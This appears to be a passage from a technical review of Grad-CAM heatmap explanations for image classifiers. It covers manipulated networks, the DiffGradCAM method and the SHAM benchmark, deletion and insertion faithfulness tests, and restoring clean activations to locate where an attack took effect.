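Viering and colleagues say that Grad-CAM is not "broken", because it has proved useful for normally trained networks and nobody designed it for deliberately altered ones. Their edits also change the architecture, so inspecting the code would reveal them. But they argue that two networks with the same outputs should have the same explanation, a requirement called implementation invariance.

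That requirement is too strong for locating a failure inside a network. Two networks can reach the same answers through different internal features, and a tool that ignored the difference could not distinguish an encoder failure from a head failure. The fault in these examples is instead that the map assigns most of the importance to a channel that hardly affects any answer. Ordinary training may never produce such a channel, but Viering and colleagues note that no one has established which conditions a network must meet for Grad-CAM to be accurate.

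### DiffGradCAM and the SHAM benchmark

Piland and colleagues responded to this kind of manipulation by changing the score that Grad-CAM explains. Their DiffGradCAM replaces the logit of class c with

Δ_c = z_c − β(all the other logits),

where β is the mean, the maximum, or a smooth approximation of the maximum called log-sum-exp. Anything that adds the same amount to every logit cancels out, so all three versions would be immune to the random-pattern trick on VGG-16. They would not necessarily resist the blank or smiley heatmaps, because in those versions the extra channel enters the first fully connected layer and reaches each logit through different weights.

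The Salience-Hoax Activation Maps (SHAM) benchmark tests resistance by retraining a network so that its heatmaps light up the edges of the image, with a bright area about as spread out as in maps from networks trained with human guidance. For DenseNet, 28 of the heatmap's 49 cells are bright. On a seven-class task of detecting fake or abnormal irises, networks trained this way scored 0.977, no worse than the 0.972 scored by networks trained on regions that people had marked as important.

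They then retrained four ImageNet networks for one pass through the data and compared the maps of 5,000 photographs before and after. The table gives the mean squared difference, so a lower figure means more resistance.

| Method | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.111 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.115 |
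| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 0.120 | 0.091 | 0.124 | 0.086 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 0.105 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.173 |

The mean version reduced the change by 55% to 84% in three networks but gave no improvement in ConvNeXt. This is a gain against one kind of manipulation, but it doesn't establish that the maps are faithful, since a method that drew the same map for every network would show no change at all. Eigen-CAM also beat Grad-CAM in three of the four networks, even though it ignores the class.

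Piland and colleagues left out tests that delete highlighted pixels, saying that these don't measure vulnerability to manipulation. But Heo and colleagues used such a test to determine which of two conflicting maps was right.

The mean version's other advantage, that it reproduces Grad-CAM on normal networks with a mean squared difference below 0.001, is a drawback for studying attacks. Suppose a region adds 5 to the logits of two rival classes out of 1,000 and nothing to the rest. The mean of the other 999 logits rises by only 0.005, so the map for either rival still gives the region 99.9% of the credit Grad-CAM would, even though the region does nothing to decide between them. If the other rival has the second-highest logit, the maximum version removes that credit, as Finer-CAM does with γ = 1. The maximum version's maps differed from Grad-CAM's by 0.03 to 0.09, and it is better suited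 to explaining why an attacked image became a "car" and not a "dog".

SHAM alters only the network's weights, so it is still unknown how DiffGradCAM behaves on attacked images and whether retraining a network against DiffGradCAM's own maps could defeat it.

### Faithfulness tests in 2026

The most common test of faithfulness deletes pixels, starting with the brightest on the map, and plots how quickly the class's probability falls. A smaller area under the curve means the brightest pixels mattered more to the prediction. An insertion test restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better.

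By this standard, Grad-CAM often does well. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports a deletion area of 0.081 for Grad-CAM over 200 test images, compared with 0.211 for random deletion, and an insertion area of 0.888, compared with 0.605. Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps that fitted the fingers tightly, but it scored worse, with a deletion area of 0.110 and an insertion area of 0.774. When the network received only the region that Grad-CAM++ highlighted, its confidence fell by 97.4% on average, compared with 53.7% for Grad-CAM. *AgroVisNet* (2026), on plant diseases, also reports a smaller confidence loss with Grad-CAM (41.5%) than with Grad-CAM++ (61.6%), and randomising the last stage and the head of its network made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform.

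However, beating random deletion is a weak test. In a photograph of a hand, any heatmap that highlights the hand will pass, whichever features of the hand the network uses.

The scores also depend on how the test removes information. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared heatmap methods on breast MRI scans and found Grad-CAM among the best class-specific ones, but the ranking changed considerably depending on which values replaced the deleted pixels. On scans without lesions, Grad-CAM and another method had similar scores but noticeably different maps, so a good score is not enough to identify one map as correct.

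*How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) evaluated Grad-CAM on 90 versions of three networks, with accuracies from 10% to 80%. One standard measure of faithfulness showed no consistent relation to accuracy, so a network that classifies well doesn't necessarily have trustworthy maps. Explanations were less faithful for VGG16, which many heatmap studies of attacks used, than for ResNet50 or ConvNeXt. Eshghi and colleagues add that a faithful map can look wrong to people because it may reveal a shortcut that the network uses.

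### From a bright region to a claim about a layer

Computing a heatmap doesn't change the network, so the map alone can't show that a region or a layer caused an error. In Heo and colleagues' manipulated DenseNet121, two maps highlighted different pixels as important, and only removing pixels showed which ones the network used.

For an attacked image, the corresponding intervention is to restore clean activations. Suppose the map for the wrong class is bright in 20 of the 196 cells of VGG-16's last convolutional layer. A researcher can restore the clean activations in those cells, much as Coppola and Lee mixed clean and attacked channels, and measure how much of the original margin returns. Restoring 20 randomly chosen cells gives a baseline. The heatmap marked a place where the attack had its effect if restoring the bright cells recovers much more of the margin than the baseline, but not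 if it recovers the same amount or less.

Even a successful restoration would not show that the failure began in that layer, because its activations also reflect changes the attack caused in earlier layers. To find where the disturbance grew, the researcher would have to repeat the restoration at several layers and measure how far the attack had moved the features at each one.
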